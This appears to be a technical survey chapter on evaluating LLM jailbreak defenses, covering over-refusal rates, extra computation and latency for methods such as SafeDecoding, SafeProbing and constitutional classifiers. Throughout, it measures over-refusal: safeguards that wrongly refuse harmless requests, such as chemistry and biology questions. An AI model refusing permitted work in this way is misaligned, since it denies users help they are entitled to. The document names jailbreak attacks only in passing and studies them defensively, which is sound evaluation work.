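An average over many tasks can hide severe damage to one of them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a safeguard that Anthropic built to block help with chemical weapons. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, but its false-positive rate was 26.05% on the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and 1.50% on the easier chemistry questions in MMLU. Few conversations involve advanced chemistry, so the overall figure barely reflects the experience of a research chemist.

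Some restrictions do not appear as refusals. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it had blocked almost all biology queries to Claude Fable 5 at launch and sent them to a less capable model. A judge that counts refusals could record all of these as answered. A separate restriction, on work to develop advanced language models, was at first invisible to users. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It would presumably affect a large share of the requests from people who build such models. An evaluator should compare answer quality separately for each subject.

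Judges that reward length or politeness can fail to notice when an answer has become evasive. Suppose a user asks how to remove a wasp nest from a shed, and the undefended model gives a usable method in three sentences. The defended model thanks the user for caring about safety, describes the ecological value of wasps and recommends a professional. A judge may score the longer reply as highly as the useful one. The evaluator can guard against this by listing in advance the facts a good answer must contain and checking only for those.

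Single-turn tests miss damage that builds up during a conversation. SafeDecoding intervenes at the start of every reply, so the user risks an unnecessary refusal at each turn. If a defense adds a 0.5% chance of refusal per turn, and the turns are independent, it will refuse at least once in about 9.5% of 20-turn conversations. Real turns are not independent, since an earlier exchange about poisons can make a later "How long does that take?" look suspicious. When Sharma and colleagues tuned their classifiers, they allowed a false-positive rate of up to 5% on single-turn queries, but a rise of no more than 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn ones.

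English-only test sets are a particular problem for defenses that control the opening words of a reply. D-STT would make Llama 2 start its answer to a Spanish question with "I", which could push the rest of the reply into English or produce an awkward mixture of the two languages. An English benchmark cannot show this, and an English keyword list would miss refusals in Spanish. The evaluator should test each language that the deployed system supports, using a judge that can read that language.

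Finally, the developers of a defense may choose the harmless prompts, or tune the defense on them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) adjusted two versions of Anthropic's safeguard until each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Their refusal rates on WildChat therefore reflect only the tuning target. On Anthropic's own traffic, one version refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%. Both rates are low, but one is almost twice the other, a difference that did not appear on WildChat.

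### When an over-refusal set exaggerates

Sets such as XSTest have the opposite bias. Their authors collect requests that models are likely to refuse wrongly, so the false refusal rate on them is far higher than in ordinary use. To estimate the overall effect, the evaluator needs s, the share of real requests that sound sensitive:

overall rise = s × (rise on sensitive-sounding requests) + (1 − s) × (rise on all other requests).

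In Wang and colleagues' tests, SafeDecoding raised Llama2-7b's refusal rate on XSTest by 8.4 percentage points according to the model judge and 38.8 points according to the keyword rule. If 2% of an operator's traffic is sensitive-sounding and nothing else changes, the overall refusal rate would rise by 0.02 × 8.4, or 0.17 points, using the model judge's figure and by 0.78 points using the keyword rule's. The table repeats the calculation for other traffic shares, which are illustrative.

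| Share of sensitive-sounding requests | Overall rise, model judge (points) | Overall rise, keywords (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 2% | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 3.88 |
| 40% | 3.36 | 15.52 |

A homework helper might fall near the top of the table and a service for security engineers or emergency doctors near the bottom, so operators have to estimate the share from their own logs, for example by having people label a random sample. The estimate will still be rough, because real sensitive-sounding requests are probably less extreme than those in XSTest.

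If the defense also raises the refusal rate on the remaining 98% of requests by 0.1 percentage points, the total rises from 0.17 to 0.27 points. A test with 500 ordinary questions would contain an average of 0.5 such refusals, so finding none would not rule out this increase.

A rise of 0.17 points is 1,680 more refusals for every million requests. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how refusals affect users from the public logs of 15 deployed models, by comparing what users did after a model refused a prompt with what they did after the same model answered a nearly identical one. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal lowered the chance that the user continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. At those rates, 1,680 more refusals would mean that about 50 to 290 fewer conversations continue. The other models showed no distinguishable effect. In one case the estimate was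 positive because persistent users kept retrying the refused request, so continued use does not always mean that the user is satisfied.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much the two kinds of result can differ. Beam, a language model, answered a smaller share of harmless requests related to safety topics than comparable models. But it refused 2.3% of 100,000 WildChat prompts, compared with 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B and 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Its extra caution evidently did not extend to general requests. Some WildChat prompts may be harmful, so not every refusal was a mistake. The sample also included only English, single-turn prompts, so it has two of the blind spots described above.

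Over-refusal sets also become less sensitive as models improve. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several recent models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 5. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest, but 15.2% to 45.2% of FalseReject, a newer and harder set. Most XSTest prompts now seem to be almost as far from these models' refusal boundary as mathematics questions are. A defense on a current model could therefore leave the XSTest rate unchanged and still cause many refusals on FalseReject. Neither rate should be used in the traffic calculation without checking that real sensitive-sounding requests resemble the set.

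With a hosted model, the evaluator also has to find out which part of the system refused. In the same study, the provider's classifier blocked Opus 5's reply on 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for 73.7% of the apparent over-refusal. An evaluator who compares a defended open-weight model with a hosted one would be comparing different combinations of safeguards.

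### Refusal rates on real traffic

Anthropic has published refusal rates on its own users' requests, which few developers of defenses can measure. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports a rise of 0.38 points, or 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations. The paper describes the rise as not statistically significant, but its graph uses separate confidence intervals for the guarded and unguarded systems. If both systems handled the same replies, 19 conversations changed in one direction and none in the other, because the classifiers can only add refusals. McNemar's test would then give a p-value of about 0.000004, so the rise, though small, was almost certainly real.

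Over-refusal also depended on how much the safeguard covered. The 0.38-point version blocked only chemical-weapons content. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improved method to the rules from their earlier red-teaming test, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate on production traffic was about 1.74%.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the successor as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, recording what it would have blocked without affecting users. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, 87% lower than the original system's. Some of the flagged queries were presumably harmful, so the false-positive rate may be slightly lower than 0.05%.

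The 87% drop is relative to the old rate of 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues also measured a recalibrated version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production queries, and the drop from that rate is about a third. Two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but they were less robust to attacks or needed more computation. Much of the improvement since 2025 therefore seems to come from stricter limits on false positives, which a developer can choose.

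Developers can also tighten the limits. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign, and that it had made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that a score taken with the classifiers on can become outdated, because Anthropic can retune them at any time. A published refusal rate therefore needs a date, a model and a list of the topics the safeguard covers.

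These rates do not apply to expert mixing. Anthropic's systems are classifiers, including probes that read the model's hidden states, and they stop an answer without changing the probabilities of its tokens. Requests they do not flag get the same answers the undefended model would give. SafeDecoding changes the opening probabilities of every answer, so it can affect many more harmless requests. A developer can achieve a rate of 0.05% with a narrow classifier trained on large amounts of data, but an expert trained on a small set of refusals may do much worse.

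An operator can measure the rate for a token-mixing defense by replaying logged requests through the defended and undefended models. This takes more work than testing a classifier in shadow, because the defense has to generate its own answer to each request. The sample also has to be large, because the smallest change that is significant at the usual 5% level under McNemar's test is six newly refused requests with none newly answered. If the rate rises by 0.17 points, an evaluator would need about 3,600 requests to expect six new refusals. Sampling sensitive-sounding requests more heavily and then weighting them by their real share reduces that number, but the ordinary requests still need their own sample.

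## Counting the extra computation

A defense can require more computation even if it leaves the model's answers and refusals unchanged. An evaluator can estimate much of the extra computation by counting forward passes, and then compare the estimate with measured times.

### Forward passes per answer

An undefended model needs N forward passes to write an N-token answer, counting prefill as the first. The table shows how many passes each kind of defense adds, using a 300-token answer as an example.

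| Defense | Extra passes | Example, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing one stored token | none | 0 |
| Expert mixing for the first m tokens | m by the expert | m = 2: 2 |
| Expert mixing throughout | N by the expert | 300 |
| Scoring K candidates at every step | K × N by the safety model | K = 10: 3,000 |
| Keeping the safest of n answers | (n − 1) × N by the main model, n by the safety model | n = 10: 2,700 and 10 |
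| Checking the text at a share s of steps | s × N by the checking model | s = 0.2: 60 |

A forward pass through a model with 1 billion parameters needs far less arithmetic than a pass through one with 13 billion. A processor with spare capacity can also run several passes as one batch, so scoring ten candidates rarely takes ten times as long as scoring one.

The time a pass takes also depends on how many tokens it reads. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer, the main model reads 1,299 tokens, since it never reads its own last token. SafeDecoding's expert, which covers two output tokens, reads 1,001. The defense therefore adds less than 1% to the number of passes but 77% to the number of tokens read. The extra time falls between these figures, because prefill processes the prompt's tokens in parallel and spends much less time on each than decoding does.

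### Memory for the expert

A separate expert as large as the main model doubles the memory for weights, adding 14 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each. Xu and colleagues avoid this by fine-tuning their expert with LoRA, which keeps the original weights unchanged. For each matrix it adjusts, LoRA learns two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. Xu and colleagues use thin matrices 16 numbers wide. In Llama 2 7B, where the large matrices are typically 4,096 by 4,096, each thin pair has about 131,000 numbers. An adapter for two matrices in each of the 32 layers, a common choice, takes up about 17 MB.

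The adapter saves memory but no computation, because every expert pass still runs through all of the base model's weights. The expert also needs its own KV cache, since the adapter changes the keys and values. Llama 2 7B stores about 0.5 MB of cache per token, so a 1,000-token prompt needs a second cache of about 0.5 GB, roughly thirty times the size of the adapter. SafeDecoding can delete this cache after the second output token. A defense that mixes throughout the answer has to keep it until the end, which roughly halves the number of conversations that fit into a server's cache memory.

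Xu and colleagues also trained a universal expert, based on Vicuna, that protected other models about as well as their own experts did. On Guanaco, another open chat model, the GCG attack succeeded 20% of the time with the universal expert and 18% with Guanaco's own. An operator with several models could therefore train a single expert, but servers running any model other than Vicuna would also have to hold Vicuna's weights, so they would lose the memory saving.

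A small expert model needs less computation and memory than a large one. The TinyLlama expert in SSD, the method of Wang and colleagues, takes up about 2.2 GB, compared with 26 GB for Llama2-13b. The expert must share the main model's vocabulary, however, so they used a different small model, Llama3.2-1b, to protect Llama3.1-8b.

### Speculative decoding

A small expert can also make up for its extra computation by drafting tokens for the large model. This technique, speculative decoding, saves time because a processor can read several tokens in one pass almost as quickly as one. As in SSD, the small model drafts a few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The software keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one the large model would not have chosen, and replaces that one.

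Under some decoding strategies, ordinary speculative decoding produces exactly the text that the large model would have written alone. SSD compares the draft with a mixture of the two models, so its answers can differ from the large model's.

SSD drafts three tokens per round, so each round takes three passes by the small model and one by the large model. Every round yields at least one token, because a rejected draft token is replaced. If each drafted token is accepted with probability a, a round yields 1 + a + a² tokens on average. A 300-token answer thus takes between 100 and 300 passes by the large model and between 300 and 900 by the small one.

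The table estimates the time per token relative to the large model alone. It assumes that the time a pass takes is proportional to the model's number of parameters, which probably makes the small model look somewhat faster than it is.

| Chance of acceptance | Tokens per round | Relative time, 7B model | Relative time, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.24 | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| 0.4 | 1.56 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
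| 0.6 | 1.96 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 2.44 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Drafting saves more time on a larger model because the drafts take little computation by comparison. It can also slow the system down. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the estimate exceeds 1 when the chance of acceptance falls below about 0.35. This is most likely to happen under attack, when the expert drafts a refusal and the large model would comply.

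### Published time ratios

The usual measure of slowdown is the average token generation time ratio:

ATGR = average time per token with the defense / average time per token without it.

A value of 1.07 means each token takes 7% longer on average. The table's figures for Llama2-13b and for SSD come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest come from Xu and colleagues.

| Defense | Vicuna-7B | Llama2-7b | Llama2-13b |
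|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0.88 | 0.88 | |
| Self-reminder | 1.01 | 1.01 | |
| In-context defense | 1.01 | 1.01 | |
| Retokenization | 1.04 | 1.03 | |
| SafeDecoding | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Self-examination | 1.18 | 1.45 | |
| Paraphrase | 1.80 | 2.15 | |
| SSD | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

SSD was faster than no defense on all three models, and the speedup was greatest on the largest model, as the estimate predicts. Under the same assumptions, ratios of 0.89 and 0.71 would imply that the models accepted about half of the drafted tokens. However, SSD also lowered the models' GSM8K scores. Wang and colleagues give no ratio for Llama 3.1, the newest model they tested.

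"Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding" compares SSD with a model that writes one token per pass. An operator who already uses speculative decoding should time SSD against that instead. SSD could be faster or slower, because mixing pulls the large model's choices towards the draft model's, so more drafted tokens are accepted, while disagreements about safety reduce acceptance. The saving also shrinks on a busy server, where other users' requests already fill the capacity that drafting relies on.

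Wang and colleagues also list SafeDecoding at 1.07 on Vicuna and 1.03 on Llama2-7b, the same values that Xu and colleagues published. The two teams used different prompts, so the match may be a coincidence, or Wang and colleagues may have reused the earlier figures. The match is therefore weak evidence that anyone has independently reproduced the results.

### Why a filter can seem faster than no defense

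The perplexity filter has a ratio of 0.88, even though GPT-2 has to calculate each prompt's perplexity before the main model starts. The ratio is almost certainly this low because the system answers blocked prompts with a stock refusal, "Sorry, I cannot answer your question", without running the main model.

The sample supports this explanation. Xu and colleagues timed 80 prompts, with 10 harmful ones from each of six attacks and 20 harmless ones. The filter stopped all the GCG attacks and had almost no effect on the others, so it probably blocked 10 of the 80. If those 10 took no time and the other 70 ran at normal speed, the average would be 70/80 = 0.875, which rounds to the published 0.88. This would also explain why the value is the same for both models.

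The calculation works only if each prompt counts equally, whatever the length of its answer. If total time were divided by total tokens, ten short stock refusals would barely change the result. Equal weighting also matters for SafeDecoding, because its extra work comes at the start of the answer and slows a short refusal more per token than a long explanation. Three quarters of the prompts were harmful, so many of the defended answers were probably short refusals. SafeDecoding's slowdown on ordinary long answers could therefore be lower than 3% to 7%.

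A more serious problem is that over-refusal can lower ATGR, which makes a defense look faster. On ordinary traffic without GCG prompts, an accurate perplexity filter would save no time, so its ratio would be slightly above 1. A badly tuned filter that blocked harmless prompts would have a lower ratio. In tests by Gao and colleagues, a perplexity filter seems to have blocked about half of a set of harmless instructions, which would give a ratio of about 0.5 on those prompts. Evaluators can avoid this error by timing only harmless requests that both systems answered, and by reporting the time for harmful requests separately.

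For self-examination, Xu and colleagues took care to calculate the ratio from the original answer, before the filter could replace it with a stock refusal. For paraphrase, GPT-3.5 rewords the prompts, so if they called it over the internet, the ratios of 1.80 and 2.15 partly reflect the speed of a hosted service.

### Other costs that ATGR can miss

Xu and colleagues left defenses that at least double the time per token out of their published comparison, so it doesn't show how much time defenses usually add. They kept Paraphrase, which has a ratio of 2.15 on Llama 2, perhaps because they applied the limit to the average of the two models, which is 1.98. SafeDecoding is the only decoding-time defense in their table, so its 3% to 7% overhead doesn't indicate how it compares with others of its kind.

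ATGR also depends on which tokens the evaluator counts. Suppose a system writes ten 300-token answers, one after another, and shows the user the safest. Dividing the total time by all 3,000 tokens gives a ratio close to 1, but dividing it by the 300 tokens the user received gives about 10. Only the larger figure reflects the extra computation the operator has to run.

Extra hardware can also hide the added computation. If an expert runs on a second processor in parallel with the main model, the ratio may stay near 1 even though the system uses twice as many processors. Evaluators should therefore report the number and type of processors, the peak memory and the number of requests the system can handle at once.

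Finally, the ratio excludes training. Wang and colleagues point this out for their comparison with Deep-Align, whose ratio is 1.00 because all of its extra work happens before deployment. The amount of training varies widely between defenses. Xu and colleagues need at most 72 short examples. To train their safety classifier, Einbinder and colleagues sampled 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts for one dataset and had a language model label all 120,000.

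### Scoring candidates only after a rejection

Scoring every candidate at every step adds the most passes in the table at the start of this section, but a defense can avoid many of them. Value-filtered decoding, the method of Einbinder and colleagues, redraws a token only when its estimated chance of a safe ending falls below a threshold. A small three-layer network estimates that chance from the main model's hidden state after the token. The main model has to read an accepted token anyway to choose the next one, so a well-designed implementation needs almost no extra computation when the first draw is accepted.

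The software makes extra passes only when the filter rejects the first draw. It then draws the remaining K − 1 candidates and uses the first one the filter accepts. If the filter rejects all of them, it uses the one with the highest estimate. By contrast, ARGS and controlled decoding evaluate K candidates at every step.

The threshold is set from α, the share of safe answers that the operator allows the filter to disturb. This α is unrelated to SafeDecoding's strength setting. A higher α makes the filter stricter and leads to more rejections. The table gives the speed in tokens per second on HH-RLHF and the share of answers identical to the undefended model's.

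| α | K = 10 | K = 40 | K = 80 | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70.0 | 68.9 | 66.7 | 83% |
| 0.25 | 66.8 | 65.4 | 61.7 | 64% |
| 0.45 | 62.9 | 61.7 | 56.5 | 44% |
| 0.65 | 58.8 | 57.4 | 51.9 | 31% |
| 0.85 | 48.8 | 44.7 | 40.0 | 13% |

The threshold affected speed more than the number of candidates did. At K = 40, raising α from 0.05 to 0.85 cut the speed by 35%. Raising K from 10 to 80 cut it by 5% at the mildest threshold and by 18% at the strictest, where the software needed the extra candidates more often. The same pattern appeared on BeaverTails, another safety dataset, but the strictest threshold cut the speed less there (23% at K = 40).

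Einbinder and colleagues found no discernible effect of K on safety or helpfulness, though with standard errors of up to 3.5 percentage points they could have missed a small one. Their main experiments used 40 candidates, but on this evidence 10 would have done as well and run slightly faster. The strictest threshold, α = 0.85, is also hard to justify. At K = 40, the share of safe answers on HH-RLHF was 84% without the defense, 93.5% at α = 0.45 and 96.0% at α = 0.85. Raising α from 0.45 to 0.85 therefore gained 2.5 points, which could be chance, and reduced speed by 28%. Einbinder and colleagues also advise against α = 0.85 because it does little to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour.

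The table has no row for the undefended model, so ATGR cannot be calculated from it. If the undefended model is at least as fast as the mildest setting, ATGR at α = 0.85 and K = 40 is at least 1.54.

Einbinder and colleagues describe the speed of value-filtered decoding as relatively competitive with that of ARGS, CARDS and controlled decoding. They report only a slight slowdown at stricter settings for their method and for CARDS, which also draws further candidates only after a rejection, but a loss of 35% is more than slight. ARGS scores 40 candidates at every step yet is not much slower, probably because the processor handles them as one batch in little more time than a single token takes. ARGS also does the same work per step at every strength, whereas value-filtered decoding has to run a second round after a rejection.

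Measured speed also depends on the software. Einbinder and colleagues wrote a second version for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers. It was faster, and its speed was similar at α = 0.05 and α = 0.85 but fell as K increased. Timings from research code can therefore mislead an operator about which setting to change to reduce latency.

### Checking one claim at a time

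*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) reduces the computation spent on rejected text by going back only a short way. Its method, claim-based stream decoding (CSD), treats each stretch of text up to a likely full stop or line break as a claim. A separate safety classifier checks the text after each claim. If it flags the claim, the software deletes it and the model writes it again. If the model gets stuck, the software adds random noise to its KV cache so that it produces something different.

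Suppose an answer has 15 claims of 20 tokens each, and the classifier rejects a tenth of all attempts at a claim. If the model rewrites only the rejected claims, it writes about 333 tokens on average to produce the 300-token answer. If the software instead regenerated the whole answer whenever the finished text contained a flagged claim, only 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, of the answers would pass, and the model would write about 1,460 tokens on average.

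The classifier also adds computation. With a 100-token prompt, it reads 3,900 tokens over the 15 claims if it rereads everything at each check. If it caches the claims it has already approved, it reads only 400.

Kang and colleagues measured the time per answer:

- Best-of-N, which writes ten answers and keeps the safest, took more than 40 seconds.
- CSD took about 7 seconds.
- CSD with caching took less than 5 seconds.

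Best-of-N also had the highest average risk score of the three, so it gave the least protection despite the extra computation. Judging by its run time, the system seems to have written the ten answers largely one after another, since CSD wrote and checked a whole answer in 7 seconds. Writing them in parallel would shorten the wait without reducing the computation.

The comparison does not include the undefended model. If one plain answer takes about 4 seconds, a tenth of the best-of-N time, CSD took roughly 1.75 times as long and the cached version up to 1.25 times as long. The ratio could be lower for ordinary users, because Kang and colleagues mainly tested harmful requests, and harmless requests should cause fewer rewrites. The ratio also depends on the setting that controls how readily the software backtracks. Stricter values lowered the risk in their tests, but Kang and colleagues do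 not report how the run time changed.

Kang and colleagues present a theorem that CSD without the random disturbances gives the same distribution of answers as restarting from scratch until an answer passes. This cannot hold in general. Suppose a model opens with sentence A or sentence B equally often, every continuation of A is safe, and half the continuations of B are unsafe. Restarting would make A the opening in two thirds of accepted answers, because half of the answers that begin with B fail. CSD rewrites only the last claim, which leaves A's share at one half. Both methods return safe text, but CSD saves computation partly by keeping openings that restarting would more often discard.

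### Checking at random steps

SafeProbing, the method in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, checks the unfinished answer at a random 20% of decoding steps in its main experiments. Each check temporarily appends "Note that this is" to the answer and calculates the probability that "illegal and unethical" comes next. Because this continuation is fixed, one forward pass gives the probability of every token in it. If the average negative log-probability falls below 2.0, a geometric mean probability above about 13.5% per token, SafeProbing stops the answer and returns a stock refusal. A LoRA-tuned copy of the model runs the checks, while the original model writes the answer.

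Counting passes underestimates this method's slowdown. The slowdown grows by 12 percentage points for every additional 5% of steps checked, so each check takes about as long as generating 2.4 tokens. One likely reason is that the tuned copy has to read the added phrase and all the text since the last check, and it needs its own cache to avoid rereading the rest.

The next table shows the slowdown and the percentage of jailbreak prompts that received a safe reply on Qwen2.5-7B. AutoDAN-Turbo, ReNeLLM and DRA are jailbreak attacks. The slowdown for 20% is an extrapolation.

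| Steps checked | Slowdown | AutoDAN-Turbo | ReNeLLM | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only after the last token | not reported | 28.8 | 33.1 | 61.5 |
| 5% | 1.12 | 93.1 | 81.5 | 93.3 |
| 10% | 1.24 | 95.6 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| 15% | 1.36 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| 20% | about 1.48 | 96.0 | 87.9 | 95.6 |

Most of the protection comes from the first 5%. Going from 5% to 20% blocks 2 to 6 more attacks per hundred but roughly quadruples the added time. An operator could reasonably choose 5%, although the headline results come from the setting that adds the most computation.

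SafeProbing also causes some over-refusal. With the trained checker, Qwen2.5 refused 18 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts and Mistral-7B refused 11. Backtranslation, a defense that has the model guess the request behind its own reply and tests whether it would refuse that request, led to far more refusals (37 and 57). But these counts may include prompts that the undefended models would also refuse. With an untrained checker and a looser threshold of 1.0, the models refused only 10 and 2 prompts, so the undefended models are unlikely to refuse more than that. The trained defense therefore added at least about 8 refusals on Qwen2.5 and 9 on Mistral, or 3 to 4 percentage points.

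Changing the threshold changes the number of refusals without adding passes. With the untrained checker on Mistral, raising the threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 increased XSTest refusals from 17 to 51. Checking more often takes more time and also gives more chances of a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 300-token answer would be stopped wrongly 1.5% of the time with 15 checks and 5.8% of the time with 60. Checks on the same answer are not independent, so the real difference is probably smaller. Evaluators should measure refusals at every checking frequency they time.

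## Measuring the wait for the first word and the whole answer

A chat user waits first for the answer to begin and then for it to finish. Defenses that mix in an expert model at the start of an answer, such as SafeDecoding, add nearly all their delay to the first wait, and the average time per token barely reflects that delay.

### From the request to the last word

*FairBatching* (2025), a paper on scheduling requests, divides the time to first token into queueing, when the request waits for a free processor, and prefill, when the model processes the prompt. The rest of the response time is spent decoding the remaining tokens. A defense can lengthen the wait for the first token by doing extra work before it, or by holding back finished text until it passes a check.

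Suppose the main model takes 300 ms to process a prompt and 20 ms for each token after the first. With no queue, a 400-token answer starts after 300 ms and ends after 300 + 399 × 20 = 8,280 ms. If a defense adds an expert model of the same size, which runs after the main model on the same processor and only for the first two tokens, the expert takes another 300 ms to process the prompt before the first token and another 20 ms for the second. The first token then appears after 600 ms, twice the original wait, but the answer ends after 8,600 ms, only 3.9% later.

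An evaluator who timed only the tokens after the first would barely notice the defense, since their average time rises from 20 to 20.05 ms. The same 320 ms slows shorter answers proportionally more, adding 14% to the total time for a 100-token answer and 47% for a 20-token one.

The first wait also matters more to a reader, because the screen is blank until the text starts. Adults read English at roughly 250 words a minute, or five to six tokens a second, while this model writes 50 tokens a second. Once the text has started, the model could slow down a good deal before the reader caught up. If another program consumes the answer, only the total time matters.

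An operator can remove the delay by running the expert on a second processor alongside the main model, which brings the first token back to about 300 ms. The expert would be busy for only 320 ms per answer, so several main models could share its processor, though their requests would sometimes have to queue. Running both models at once on a single processor helps less, because the prefill of a long prompt tends to use most of the processor's arithmetic capacity, and two simultaneous prefills slow each other down. Decoding leaves arithmetic capacity for a second model because, according to *LazyAttention* (2026), its speed is usually limited by memory.

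The first token can also appear before the model has processed the prompt. Gu and colleagues' method takes the first token from a stored distribution that does not depend on the prompt, so the software could display "I" immediately. The second token would still have to wait for prefill, so an evaluator should also record the time to the first few words.

Models that write out a safety check before answering produce their first token well before the first word of the answer. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains a model to summarise its intended answer and check it for safety before responding. Its developers acknowledge that the extra tokens may slow harmless requests, and they built a version that skips the check for ordinary requests. At 20 ms per token, a 150-token check would delay the answer by three seconds without affecting the time to first token.

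### Long prompts and busy servers

The expert's delay grows with prompt length. If prefill time is proportional to length, a prompt ten times as long takes the main model 3,000 ms and the defended system 6,000 ms. The full 400-token answer then takes 14,000 ms instead of 10,980 ms, an increase of 28%.

Servers can shorten prefill by storing the KV cache of recurring text, such as a system prompt or earlier turns of a conversation. If only the last tenth of the long prompt is new, the main model again needs about 300 ms. But unless the server has also stored the expert's cache, the expert must process the whole prompt, and the first token arrives after 3,300 ms instead of 300 ms. A test with short, single-turn prompts would not reveal this delay.

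Some prompt-side defenses also have trouble with long prompts. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) gives the time that several of them added on Llama-3.1-8B when the prompt contained 64 example exchanges:

- SafeEnd, the paper's own method, which appends one safety example, added about 0.05 seconds.
- In-context defense, with ten safety examples, added about 0.3 seconds.
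- A perplexity filter added about 0.9 seconds.
- Goal prioritization, which tells the model to put safety before helpfulness, added about 7.5 seconds.

In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the perplexity filter had seemed 12% faster than no defense, evidently because blocked prompts lowered the average time. Here, the filter had to process a long prompt before the main model could start. The 7.5 seconds for goal prioritization may come partly from longer answers, since the figures include the time to generate the whole response.

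Other users' requests lengthen the wait further. Suppose requests arrive at random and the processor handles one prefill at a time, each taking s milliseconds. If prefill keeps the processor busy for a share ρ of the time, a request waits an average of ρ × s / (2 × (1 − ρ)) milliseconds before its own prefill starts. Running an expert on the same processor doubles both s and ρ. The table applies the formula to the 300 ms example and leaves out decoding.

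| Requests per second | Time to first token, undefended (ms) | With the expert (ms) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 300 | 600 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 326 | 729 | 2.2 |
| 1.0 | 364 | 1,050 | 2.9 |
| 1.5 | 423 | 3,300 | 7.8 |

Real servers batch requests, so the numbers will differ, but a test on an idle server will still understate the delay. The expert's prefill can also interrupt and slow answers that other users are already receiving, even when their requests needed no extra work.

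Few tests measure how these defenses affect the wait for the first word or the whole answer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests defenses that adjust one layer's hidden states on Llama-3.3-70B. The undefended model took 60.88 ms per token, and the paper attributes the small differences under steering to measurement noise. The researchers ran one request at a time and explicitly make no claim about batched serving.

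### Holding back text until a check clears it

A defense that checks the answer at intervals can let the user read unchecked text or hold back each stretch until its check is complete. SafeProbing's published slowdowns imply that one check takes about as long as generating 2.4 tokens, which is 48 ms in the example. The table shows how different intervals would affect the 400-token answer, ignoring the time the checker needs to read the prompt.

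| When the software releases text | First words (ms) | Complete answer (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| As the model writes it, without checks | 300 | 8,280 |
| After a check every 5 tokens | 428 | 12,120 |
| After a check every 20 tokens | 728 | 9,240 |
| After one check of the whole answer | 8,328 | 8,328 |

With frequent checks, the user sees the first words sooner but waits longer for the whole answer. A single check at the end adds almost nothing to the total time, but the user sees nothing for over eight seconds. An evaluator who compared only total times would choose the option with the longest wait for the first word.

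*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* reports that SafeProbing adds 0.64 seconds per answer on Just-Eval when it checks 5% of steps. Answers take 1.12 times as long with the defense, so the undefended answers must have taken about 5.3 seconds. The figure doesn't show when the user would notice the delay, because that depends on how the software releases the text.

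The release rule matters even more for *DoubtProbe*, which checks the prompt while the main model writes. The published algorithm holds the answer in a buffer until the check passes and the model has finished writing, then releases all of it. The reported increase in total time is only 5%, but a service that normally shows text as it is written could no longer do so. An operator could instead release the buffer as soon as the check passes, so that the first words wait only for the check, which requires several model calls.

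### Why refusals make a defense look faster

A refusal is usually a sentence or two long, so a defense that refuses more requests can have a lower average time even though it slows every request it answers. In the first example, a 20-token refusal takes 1,000 ms with the expert and a 400-token answer takes 8,600 ms. If the defense wrongly refuses a share r of the requests that the undefended model would answer, the average is 8,600 − 7,600 × r. At r = 4.2%, this equals the undefended model's 8,280 ms, and at r = 10%, the defended system seems 5% faster.

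Long and colleagues timed harmful and harmless queries separately. Combining a safety reminder with example responses cut the average time on harmful queries from 3.51 to 2.98 seconds but raised it on harmless ones from 3.56 to 3.98 seconds, or 12%. Averaging the two groups with equal weight would nearly cancel these changes and make the defense look about 2% faster than no defense. Having the model first describe the image in words slowed harmful queries by 6% and harmless ones by 37%.

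The most detailed timings of this kind come from *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers converted 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to speech and sent them to ten open models that take speech as input. They tested two defenses, a classifier called VoiceShield that screens the audio and a defensive system prompt. For each defense, they separated the requests that all ten models refused from those that all ten answered. The table gives the number of requests in each group, the average length of the reply and the average time.

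| Defense | Refused by all | Tokens | Seconds | Answered by all | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 78 | 2.79 | 23 | 276 | 6.35 |
| VoiceShield | 87 | 77 | 1.96 | 14 | 296 | 6.57 |
| Defensive prompt | 100 | 52 | 2.38 | 2 | 222 | 4.45 |

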